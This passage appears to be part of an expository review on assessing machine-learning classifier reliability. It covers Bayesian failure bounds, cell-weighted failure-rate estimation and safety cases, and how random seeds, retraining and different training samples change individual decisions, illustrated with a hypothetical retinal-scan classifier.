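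Confidence falls partly because the method assumes the worst case. A real assessor with half a million clean tests would also consider that the software might be better than anyone had hoped. After a very long run without failure, somebody should still check that the tests could have revealed one. The inputs may have been too easy, or the program that marks the answers may be missing failures. Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the probability of failure. For 100,000 clean tests of software that cannot be perfect, Salako and Zhao put the 99% bound at about one failure in 21,000 if the tests are certainly independent, and at one in ten if there is a 0.35% doubt that they are.

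### False alarms and misses in the log

Bayesian inference can also go wrong when the records are incomplete. For example, a log may record that a classifier failed twice in 50,000 decisions, but not whether those failures were false alarms or missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that a worst-case method does not automatically allow for this gap.

One example is a monitor in a self-driving car that can either allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. Let $P$ be the probability that a decision is a false alarm and $Q$ the probability that it is a miss. Both are shares of all decisions, so the failure rate is $P+Q$. The assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than about one in ten billion, and believes that neither $P$ nor $Q$ can be below $10^{-15}$. As long as the monitor never fails, the assessor can make exactly the same claims from a coarse log as from a detailed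 one.

Then the monitor raises one false alarm. With a detailed log, the critic can argue that almost all of a good monitor's failures would be misses, and that a false alarm would have a probability of only $10^{-15}$, so this monitor is probably not good. The critic cannot argue this from the coarse log, which shows only "one failure", because a good monitor fails in some way about once in ten billion decisions.

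After an initial run of about $9 \times 10^{11}$ decisions without failure, the analysis of the detailed log requires another $10^{13}$ clean decisions to restore the lost confidence, while the analysis of the coarse log requires about a thousandth as many. An assessor who used the coarse log and believed the result to be pessimistic would approve the monitor far too early. The problem is worse if the assessor can set a lower limit only on $P+Q$ and not on each part. The critic may then suppose that a good monitor never raises false alarms, so a single false alarm reduces the confidence to zero and no later run of successes can restore it.

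If a log records two failures but not whether each was a false alarm or a miss, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false alarms, for two misses and for one of each, and uses the lowest.

These numbers come from an invented scenario, and the size of the gap depends on a lower limit of $10^{-15}$ that no experiment could verify, so they do not show that coarse logs have misled assessors of real cars. The mechanism is general, though, and the clinic would also have a problem that Salako and Muhammad leave out, because they treat every recorded failure as correctly identified. A specialist sees the patients the classifier refers and will soon notice the false alarms. Nobody examines the others, so a missed referral may not be logged until the patient's sight gets worse. To count misses, the clinic would also have to send a random sample of its "no referral" patients to a specialist.

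### Adding up the failure rate cell by cell

The methods so far treat the classifier as a sealed box that passes or fails. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, also make use of how it behaves on inputs close to the ones in the test set. Their Reliability Assessment Model works in four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. The smallest distance between two examples with different labels shows how small that is.
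2. Estimate the probability $Op_i$ that the next input will fall in cell $i$. Zhao and colleagues place a small smooth hill on each recorded input and add the hills together, a method called kernel density estimation. It needs no labels.
3. Estimate the share $\lambda_i$ of each cell that the classifier mislabels, for example by drawing random points from the cell.
4. Weight each share by the probability of its cell and add up:

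$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Suppose the scan classifier's inputs fell into just three cells. The table shows the calculation for the test set and for a clinic with an old camera, where 5% of patients need referral.

| Cell | Share mislabelled | Share of test set | Share at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral needed, sharp photograph | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| No referral needed, blurred photograph | 15% | 20% | 60% |
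| Referral needed | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| **Failure rate** | | **10%** | **11.75%** |

For the test set, the sum is 3% + 3% + 4% = 10%, which matches the 100 mistakes on 1,000 scans. At the clinic, blurred photographs account for 9 of the 11.75 percentage points. A new camera would therefore do more good than a classifier that misses fewer referrals, which the clinic could not have learned from a single error rate.

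Real cells are much smaller. Zhao and colleagues' first example is a classifier of points in a square, which they cut into 62,500 cells. They also tried two artificial sets of points, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

| Data | Error on test set | Unweighted average of cells | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
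| Artificial points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the first example, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the classifier's mistakes cluster along the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common. The operational profile should have this effect.

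The large differences between the last column and the test error are harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile. If so, the error on a fresh test set is already an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$, and the two columns should roughly agree. Instead, the model's estimate is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse points and nearly three times the test error for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to robustness, which was high for the point classifiers and low for the image classifiers.

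Two of the method's assumptions probably explain more. First, many cells contain no labelled example, so the method treats the classifier's majority answer there as correct. A cell where the classifier is always wrong would then count as free of failures, which lowers the estimate. Second, for images, the method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. Most of these inputs are photographs with random specks added, which a camera would rarely produce, so this assumption can raise the estimate. The CIFAR-10 figure is best read as a failure rate on slightly altered photographs.

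The published upper confidence limits also need care, because they may be too low. For the points in a square, the limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the number printed as the variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. If the printed number is the variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

#### Larger images and moving robots

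A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Dividing each number's range in half would produce $2^{196{,}608}$ cells, too many to examine. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues examined the 23,000 most probable cells, which at 6.7 seconds each takes about 43 hours of computing. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2023) extends the method. A second network compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and the researchers estimate the profile in this smaller space. They then draw a random sample of regions around real images, measure the classifier's failures in each, and take a weighted average.

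The researchers applied this method to a simulated underwater robot that had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot that read traffic signs. The estimates stabilised as the sample of regions grew. The researchers also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately disturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated failure rate. A clinic whose camera takes ordinary photographs would surely prefer the network with ordinary training. For the wheeled robot, a standard score for finding and naming objects fell from 0.98 to 0.81 after adversarial training, and the researchers warned that a loss of this size can make a system less reliable. Comparing the method's estimates with how often a robot fails over many later missions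 would be a more convincing check.

The choice of cell size assumes a gap between the classes. Pictures of cats and lorries may well have such a gap, but eye disease develops gradually, and two almost identical retinas can fall on either side of the line for referral. The smallest distance between examples with different labels can also only shrink as more scans are added, so cells that were once small enough may become too large.

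The profile is often unknown. Developers tend to collect training data with plenty of examples of each class, which does not reflect what a clinic will see. The clinic could estimate the profile from its own unlabelled scans and keep the estimate up to date, but density estimates are poor when the data are sparse and each input consists of many numbers. The 2023 paper lists most of these difficulties and expresses doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions. When the failure rate is several per cent, though, estimating it from a random sample of labelled scans from the clinic requires far fewer assumptions. The cell method is more useful for finding where the failures come from.

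### What a safety case does with the number

Whether a failure rate of one in 10,000 is safe depends on what the failures lead to. Engineers work this out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. British law requires the nuclear industry to produce safety cases.

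*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* shows how to derive the failure rate required of a classifier, using the underwater robot as an example. The team first examined the data passed between the robot's parts and asked what would happen if each value were wrong, late or missing. If the robot misidentifies an object, for instance, it may steer erratically and come too close to an oil rig. The team then drew a fault tree, a diagram that links such an accident to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers can start with a tolerable probability for the accident and work down the tree to the failure rate that the classifier must achieve.

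Somebody still has to choose the acceptable probability of failure at the top level. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. The researchers suggest holding the robot to the standard of human divers, but note that there may be too few statistics on how often divers make mistakes. The clinic could use the miss rate of the specialists who read its scans today.

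Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming that failures are independent also applies to fault trees. Suppose that a missed referral harms a patient only if next year's examination misses the disease too. If the classifier missed the disease the first time because the signs were faint, it may well miss it again, and multiplying the two probabilities would then give far too small a probability of harm.

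Salako and Muhammad summarise two standards that guide such arguments for vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a framework for safety claims about AI in road vehicles. It adapts two older standards, one on faults in electronic systems and one on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation. Most mistakes of a trained classifier fall under the second, since nothing in the classifier has broken. ANSI/UL 4600 (second edition, 2022) gives reviewers a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims for autonomous products. That evidence can include a conservative bound on the failure rate.

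The bound applies only to the version of the classifier that passed the tests. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates or changes of environment, and they count further training as an update. A clinic that retrains its classifier after 30,000 tests without a failure must either start counting again or find good reason to believe that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

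## Whether retraining with another random seed changes the decisions

When the developer of the hypothetical scan classifier retrained it with a new random seed, the old and new copies each made 100 mistakes on the test set but disagreed with each other on 100 scans. Real networks behave similarly.

### What the seed controls

A training program takes its random numbers from a generator, and the seed sets the generator's starting point. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list what these numbers usually decide:

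- the starting weights
- the order in which the network receives the training examples
- random alterations to the training images, such as mirroring and cropping, which add variety
- random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off some of its parts at each step to discourage memorising

One source of randomness that no seed controls is the order in which a graphics processor does its arithmetic. Fast software libraries such as cuDNN do not always use the same order, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. In one test, the output of a single operation varied by 0.003%. A developer can switch this behaviour off, but doing so reduces speed by about 15%.

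Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time, such as the starting weights, over 100 training runs on CIFAR-10. The networks were about 90% accurate. Pairs of networks disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test pictures, whichever source was varied.

To find out why, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They picked one weight at random and changed its last binary digit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, one altered network was 41% accurate and the unaltered copy was 31% accurate. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate. Across 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the pictures, about the same as when every source of randomness varied at once. Training magnifies tiny differences so much that a rounding error can matter as much as a new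 set of starting weights.

The one-digit change did not alter any test predictions in a linear model, which has no intermediate layers. On handwritten digits, where the networks were 99% accurate, it produced 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied together. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment by multiplying one weight by 1.001 and found that the effect also depends on the length of training. In short runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of pictures, compared with about 8.5% for networks trained with different seeds. After 128 passes through the data, the two figures were almost equal, at 5.14% and 5.19%.

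A developer who fixes the seed and switches off the unseeded randomness can reproduce a network exactly. This is useful for finding bugs, but it does not make the network's decisions less arbitrary, because another seed would have been just as reasonable. Even a small change to the software or training data could have the same effect as a new seed.

### Stable scores, unstable decisions

Two copies of the scan classifier that each make 100 mistakes are both 90% accurate. They could still disagree on as many as 200 scans, if they have no mistakes in common, or on none, if they make the same mistakes.

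Summers and Dinneen trained 20 networks on ImageNet. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.10 percentage points, but any two networks disagreed on about 21% of the photographs. Much of the argument about seeds has been about scores, which are mostly what a researcher comparing training methods cares about. A patient, however, cares whether another seed would have produced a different decision.

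### The case against trusting a single run

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.0% and ranged from 89.0% to 90.8%. According to Picard, computer-vision researchers widely treat a difference of that size as a significant improvement, sometimes enough to publish. On ImageNet, the best and worst of 50 seeds differed by about half a percentage point, which can also be enough for a paper, even though all the runs started from the same pretrained network.

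Picard worries that the field may be searching for lucky seeds without meaning to, in which case some published gains would be due to luck. The major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, most teams try many variants before they submit, and reviewers tend to prefer high scores.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared several sources of variation on five tasks, from recognising images to predicting how protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They repeated training 200 times for each source within the training procedure. The choice of data caused the most variance. The starting weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. The total variance was similar to the typical gap between one record result and the next. Researchers who vary only the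 starting weights therefore underestimate how much luck affects a comparison, and the team recommends varying as many sources as possible.

Both papers show that a small difference between two single runs is weak evidence. Picard also concludes that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others", but the experiment does not establish this. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation would typically span about 1.8 points, which is the range Picard found. To show that the best seed had produced a better network, somebody would have to test that network on new pictures.

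### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

For each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the CIFAR-10 data), Jordan trained 60,000 networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks given 0 passes were untrained and guessed. After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.4%, and the most and least accurate networks were 1.4 points apart.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. If a seed had produced a better network, that network should have done well on both. After short training, networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but after 64 passes through the training data this correlation had almost disappeared. The quarter of networks with the best scores on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the top network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

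The same pattern appeared in individual pictures. About 36.2% of the 60,000 networks correctly labelled one particular test picture, and 60.7% correctly labelled another. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would have labelled both correctly, and 21.83% actually did. Of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test pictures, only five differed by more than two percentage points from the figure expected under independence.

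A network's test score therefore behaves like the result of 10,000 separate coin tosses, each with its own bias. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that mislabel picture $i$. Independent tosses would give the score a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the longest training, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The small excess indicates how much the networks differ in quality. Jordan proved that subtracting the predicted variance from the measured variance and multiplying the difference by $n/(n-1)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, which is accuracy over the whole population that the test pictures come from. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points, so its variance was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. For 1,000 networks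 trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points.

This largely answers Picard's stronger claim for networks trained to completion, where trying many seeds and keeping the best would mostly fit the seed to the test set. That isn't true when training stops early. After four passes through the training data, the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, of which 0.52 reflected real differences in quality.

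The result is less reassuring for patients than for researchers. Models trained with different seeds have the same true accuracy, so no seed is better overall, but the decisions for some individual patients still depend on which seed was used.

### Why runs disagree about as often as they err

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagree about as often as each one is wrong. They also proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal, on average over pairs of runs, if the collection of all possible runs is calibrated. Calibration here applies to the votes of many runs, not to the softmax confidence of one. Of the scans that 80% of the runs label "referral", for example, 80% should need referral.

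With two classes, the proof is short. Take all the scans that a share $q$ of the runs would label "referral".

1. Two runs disagree on such a scan when one labels it "referral" and the other "no referral". The probability is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
2. Because the votes are calibrated, a share $q$ of these scans need referral, and a run mislabels each of them with probability $1-q$. The remaining share, $1-q$, need no referral, and a run mislabels each of those with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore also $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
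3. The two rates are equal for every value of $q$, so they are equal over all scans together.

If 80% of runs predict referral, for example, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 32%. The retrained scan classifier fits the rule that these rates are equal, with 100 disagreements and 100 mistakes.

Jordan used the same reasoning to predict how much test scores vary. Whether a run mislabels a given scan is a coin toss with variance $q(1-q)$, whichever label is correct. That is half of the error rate $2q(1-q)$, so the average variance per scan is half of the overall error rate. If the tosses are independent and all runs have nearly the same true accuracy, then for a test set of $n$ scans

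$$\text{variance of the test score} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

For the scan classifier, this variance is $0.1/2000 = 0.00005$. Its square root is 0.0071, so the score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, or seven mistakes. The difference between two copies has a standard deviation of ten mistakes. The same figure follows from the 100 scans on which the copies disagree, because either copy is equally likely to be right on each one. If one copy made 95 mistakes and the other 105, the developer would have no good reason to prefer the first.

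The 0.7 points describe how much scores vary between copies on the same test set. Averaging the scores of many copies would remove this variation, but not the uncertainty from having only 1,000 scans.

Jordan tested the formula by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in all 511 possible ways and treating each division as a two-class task. The formula's predictions accounted for 99.6% of the task-to-task differences in variation. For tasks with $k$ classes, the proof shows only that the variation is at least the error rate divided by $nk$.

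### Using disagreement to estimate error

A clinic with many unlabelled scans could use the equality to estimate its classifier's error rate by training the classifier twice and counting the disagreements, but only if the votes are calibrated on the clinic's own scans. Checking that calibration requires labels, and with labels the clinic could count the mistakes directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is therefore circular. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, although they think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

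Retrained copies of a classifier can all agree and still be wrong. Copies of the program that always answers "no referral" would never disagree, yet each would be wrong on 20% of the test scans. The program's stated confidence of 0.8 is calibrated, but the share of copies voting for its answer is not, because that share is always 100% and the answer is right only 80% of the time.

The problem is milder in real networks. When only the starting weights differed, Jiang and colleagues' networks were wrong on 33.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures and disagreed on 30.7%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports a wider gap for 50 networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds. They were wrong on 24% of the standard test photographs and disagreed on 16%. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings,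 they were wrong on 74% and disagreed on 51%. Using disagreement to estimate error there would have given an error rate 23 percentage points too low.

Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration deteriorated as disagreement rose, and that it was worse still on a related collection that included pictures from another source. The method's guarantee is therefore weakest where a clinic would need it most. They also found that the true error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration argument does not explain. So a rise in disagreement at a new clinic is a useful warning, even if it doesn't give the error rate. Low disagreement is less reassuring, because the copies may share the same mistakes.

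Measuring churn requires no labels and no assumption about calibration. A clinic can find out how many of its patients' results depend on the seed by running two copies of the classifier, trained with different seeds, on its own scans and counting the patients for whom the decisions differ.

### Where the seed changes the quality

#### Unstable fine-tuning

One exception to Jordan's result is a training procedure that sometimes goes wrong. Developers often fine-tune a network, which means they take one that has already learned from a large general collection and train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, whose test scores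 could differ by more than 15 points. Trying several seeds and keeping the best makes sense for the larger model, because the run with the best test score also has higher true accuracy.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

The other exception is data unlike the training set, and it matters more to a clinic because it affects even well-trained networks. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on photographs and drawings of this kind. The standard deviation of true accuracy across networks was 0.257 points on a collection of sketches, compared with 0.034 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Networks that did unusually well on one unfamiliar collection were mostly no better than average on the others.

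D'Amour and colleagues attribute such differences to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that perform equally well on data like the training data. These classifiers may rely on different features of the image. The developer can't distinguish them with an ordinary test, so the seed determines which one the developer gets, and the differences appear only when the inputs no longer resemble the training data.

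One of their experiments closely resembles the invented clinic. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the seed. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On photographs from a fifth type, the copies varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones than they did on the standard test set. There were only 287 photographs from the fifth type, but the extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance, according to a test that accounted for the small sample ($p = 0.007$). Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration as each other on each of the four original camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth.

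The seed can matter much more when the images are degraded. When D'Amour and colleagues heavily pixelated the ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of their 50 networks' accuracy rose from 0.1 to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the clean photographs did not reliably indicate which networks would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. These findings are compatible with Jordan's, since networks trained with different seeds can be equally accurate for the patients a test set represents but differ in accuracy for others. A developer who expects the classifier to be used with a new camera should compare several seeds on labelled scans from that camera.

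### Seeds in fine-tuned language models

For *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. They compared the spread of the scores with how often pairs of runs gave the same answer. The table converts some of their results into error and disagreement rates. The paper labels the standard deviations in the table as variances, but its formula takes the square root.

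| Task | Average error | Standard deviation of score (points) | Disagreement between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 4.3% | 0.7 | 1.9% |
| Whether two questions match (QQP) | 8.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 15.0% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE, first setting) | 16.0% | 0.5 | 7.2% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE, second setting) | 30.4% | 18.2 | 28.2% |
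| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 21.0% | 12.2 | 23.8% |

The score on the question-matching task stays almost constant across seeds, but changing the seed still changes one answer in 25. In the first four rows, the models disagree with each other only about a third to a half as often as they make mistakes. Their votes are therefore not calibrated, and all five models make many of the same mistakes, plausibly because they start from the same pretrained model.

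The large standard deviations probably come from failed runs. For MultiRC, the published averages and spreads fit four runs at about 84% accuracy and one at about 57% that never gave the positive answer. A developer would notice such a failure on any reasonable test set. The RTE results also show how much training settings matter. Both sets of runs used essentially the same task, but the unstable runs had twice the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The data splits also differed, so the learning rate may not fully explain the instability.

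Some of the paper's other figures cannot be right. On one task, CB, it reports an average accuracy of 98.8% and disagreement between pairs of runs on 8.4% of examples, but classifiers that accurate can disagree on at most 2.4% on average. On MRPC, the paper reports that both runs were correct on only 52% of examples, and takes this as a sign that consistent answers are not always right. But two runs with 90% accuracy must both be correct on at least 80% of examples. The paper also tests only five seeds of one fairly old model, so its results cannot show how larger models behave.

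Published results often rest on even fewer runs. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, reviewed 85 language-processing papers and judged that more than half used seeds in risky ways. According to Zhou and colleagues, 24 of the 85 used a single fixed seed. Bethard also considers it risky to compare methods by varying only the seed, and recommends choosing the seed as carefully as any other training setting. Jordan's experiments support that advice for unstable fine-tuning. For a stable procedure tested on familiar data, choosing a seed brings almost no improvement, and reporting the average and spread over several seeds is more informative.

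### Making the runs agree

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces churn. Summers and Dinneen found that single networks disagreed on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures, averages of two networks on 6.9%, averages of five on 4.1% and averages of twenty on 2.0%. Training twenty networks takes twenty times as much computing as training one. A method that needs less computing saves five versions of one network during a single training run and averages their predictions. This reduced disagreement to 6.1%. Also averaging predictions over mirrored and cropped copies of each picture reduced it to 4.6%, but this takes extra computing for every prediction.

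Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, proved that several common training methods must produce models that agree closely under certain conditions. Their results concern numerical predictions, such as the probability that a scan needs referral. They measure disagreement $D$ as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. The proofs compare both models with a third, $\bar f$, whose prediction is always halfway between theirs. If MSE is a model's average squared error, then

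$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\big(\text{MSE}(f_1) + \text{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\big)$$

Suppose a patient needs referral, so the correct value is 1, and the two models predict 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25. The halfway prediction is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The formula gives $2(0.26 - 0.18) = 0.16$, which is the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.5.

The formula means that two models can differ greatly only if averaging them would greatly reduce the error. If even the best available model is hardly more accurate than either of them, the average can't be much more accurate either, so the two must be close. The average is used only as an anchor in the proof, so nobody has to build it.

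One application is stacking, in which a developer trains $k$ models and then fits a weighted combination of their predictions. Let $\bar R_k$ be the expected squared error of such a combination. Two developers who do this independently get combinations whose expected disagreement is at most

$$4(\bar R_k - \bar R_{2k})$$

If doubling the number of models would lower the squared error by 0.001, the expected disagreement is at most 0.004, or a typical difference of about 0.06 between the two predicted probabilities. The developer can estimate the improvement on held-back data and add models until it is small enough. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for larger neural networks, deeper decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds small models one after another to correct the remaining errors. The guarantee also holds when developers train on separate samples from the same population,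 which is a harder case than a change of seed.

The result for neural networks assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, including the best arrangement of its connections, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Agreement also doesn't imply accuracy, because the error may stop falling while it is still high. Close probabilities can also lead to different decisions. If the clinic refers every patient whose probability is at least 0.5, a patient with 0.51 from one model and 0.49 from the other will see a specialist only if the clinic uses the first model.

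## Whether different training data or an equally accurate model would decide otherwise

A new random seed is about the smallest change a developer can make to a classifier. A developer who retrains the hypothetical scan classifier a year later will usually have new scans as well, and could just as reasonably choose another kind of model with the same accuracy. Either change can alter a patient's label without altering the test score.

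### Agreement between training samples

Turney's *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* describes this problem in a factory. The team trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, to predict when a manufacturing process would have a low yield. The engineers had good reason to think that the causes of low yield were fairly constant. When a new batch of data produced a completely different tree, they lost confidence in the trees, even those that predicted well.

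Turney therefore treats agreement as a criterion of its own, alongside accuracy. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two training samples of the same size that come independently from the same population, and let $f_S$ be the model that an algorithm learns from $S$. The algorithm's stability is the probability that the two models give a random input the same label:

$$\text{stability} = \Pr\left[f_S(x) = f_{S'}(x)\right]$$

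To estimate how often different training data would change a classifier's labels, a developer splits the training data at random into two halves, trains a model on each, compares the models' labels on many inputs, and repeats this with new splits. With 10,000 inputs, the measured agreement between two given models has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

Turney prefers to draw $x$ evenly from all possible inputs instead of from realistic ones. If two attributes always occur together in the factory, one tree may rely on the first and another tree on the second. The trees would agree on every real case, and only unrealistic inputs would expose the difference. For photographs, such inputs would be random coloured dots, so a clinic would learn more by comparing labels on its own patients. Turney's concern is still valid, because hidden differences like these can emerge when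 a clinic buys a new camera.

High stability is easy to achieve. Turney points out that an algorithm becomes more stable whenever its built-in preference for certain models gets stronger, whether or not those models are good. Turney's extreme case is an algorithm that always gives the same answer, like the program that always outputs "no referral".

Learning theory uses "stability" in a narrower sense. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) consider how much removing or replacing one of a model's $n$ training examples can change its loss on any input. If the change is never more than $c/n$ for some constant $c$, the model's error on its training examples is a good guide to its error on new ones. This algorithmic stability guarantees little about whether models trained on two separate samples will agree. Turning one sample into the other means replacing all $n$ examples,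 and $n$ changes of size $c/n$ can add up to $c$, however large the samples are. The loss is also usually calculated from scores, and a tiny change in a score can flip a label.

### Nine chemistry data sets

*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) measures how often a classifier's predicted labels change when it is trained on a different sample. This cross-sample churn is one minus Turney's stability, calculated on realistic test inputs. Chemists use such classifiers to decide which molecules to make and test, so a changed label can redirect weeks of laboratory work.

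Each task came with only one data set, so Prastalo and Jablonka imitated new samples with bootstraps. They made each bootstrap by drawing $N$ times at random from the $N$ training molecules, putting each molecule back after drawing it. A bootstrap contains about 63% of the molecules, some more than once, and two bootstraps share about 40%. For each task, they trained ten small networks, each on its own bootstrap, and compared all 45 pairs of networks on the same test molecules. They kept the nine data sets, out of seventeen, on which the networks clearly did better than always predicting the most common class.

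| Task | Average error | Accuracy difference (points) | Churn | Change with bagging (points) | Change with joint training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury from drugs (DILI) | 27.6% | 4.1 | 16.8% | −8.4 | −2.7 |
| Breakdown by a liver enzyme (CYP2D6) | 24.8% | 4.2 | 13.3% | −7.2 | −9.3 |
| Blocking a transport protein (Pgp) | 15.8% | 2.0 | 10.3% | −4.4 | −3.6 |
| Blocking an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease (BACE) | 22.1% | 1.8 | 16.1% | −6.5 | −10.5 |
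| Light-emitting molecules (TADF) | 19.4% | 1.3 | 12.7% | −6.0 | −4.7 |
| Heat resistance of porous crystals (MOF) | 28.2% | 1.5 | 21.8% | −10.5 | −14.1 |
| Entry into the brain, first set (BBB) | 13.3% | 1.7 | 8.0% | −4.1 | −7.4 |
| Entry into the brain, second set (BBBP) | 16.2% | 1.5 | 8.5% | −4.0 | −7.0 |
| Damage to DNA (AMES) | 22.1% | 1.6 | 15.2% | −7.2 | −8.3 |

The accuracies of two networks typically differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points, but the networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. On every task, they disagreed less often than either one was wrong, so they must have shared many of their mistakes. Shortlists were even less stable than labels. Two networks' lists of the ten most promising molecules had roughly seven in common on the best task and fewer than one on the worst.

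Churn can be highest in rare classes. In the CYP2D6 data set, it was 25.1% for the 30% of molecules that the enzyme breaks down and 8.2% for the rest. If the scan classifier behaved the same way, the patients who need a specialist would have the least stable labels. More training data reduces churn, but slowly. On the BACE set, churn was 18.2% with 200 training molecules and 16.1% with all 968.

A bootstrap is an imperfect substitute for a new sample. It leaves out more than a third of the molecules, which probably increases churn, but the overlap between bootstraps probably reduces it. Each network also had its own random seed, which adds to the churn. The figures show how much churn to expect with small data sets and may not apply to a classifier trained on a million photographs.

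### Averaging and joint training

Averaging five networks trained on one bootstrap sample with different seeds hardly helped. On eight tasks, the effect ranged from a 0.3-point increase in churn to a 0.6-point decrease, and churn fell substantially, by 4.6 points, only on the porous crystals. Dropout and weight averaging during training, two other methods that leave the training data alone, did not reduce churn consistently either. Summers and Dinneen had found a large benefit from averaging over seeds, but all their networks learned from the same data. Averaging over seeds removes the churn caused by different seeds, but not the churn caused by different training samples.

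Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each network on its own bootstrap sample of the training data and averages the networks' predictions. With five networks, it cut churn by 40% to 54% on every task, with no loss of accuracy.

Part of this gain may come from the design of the experiment. Prastalo and Jablonka drew all five bootstraps from the full training set, so each bagged classifier was trained on about 99% of the molecules, while a classifier that averaged over seeds was trained on only the 63% in its single bootstrap. Two bagged classifiers therefore had nearly the same training data, which would make them agree more even if bagging did nothing to make predictions less sensitive to a change in training data. A fairer test would give each classifier a separate sample and draw its bootstraps from that sample.

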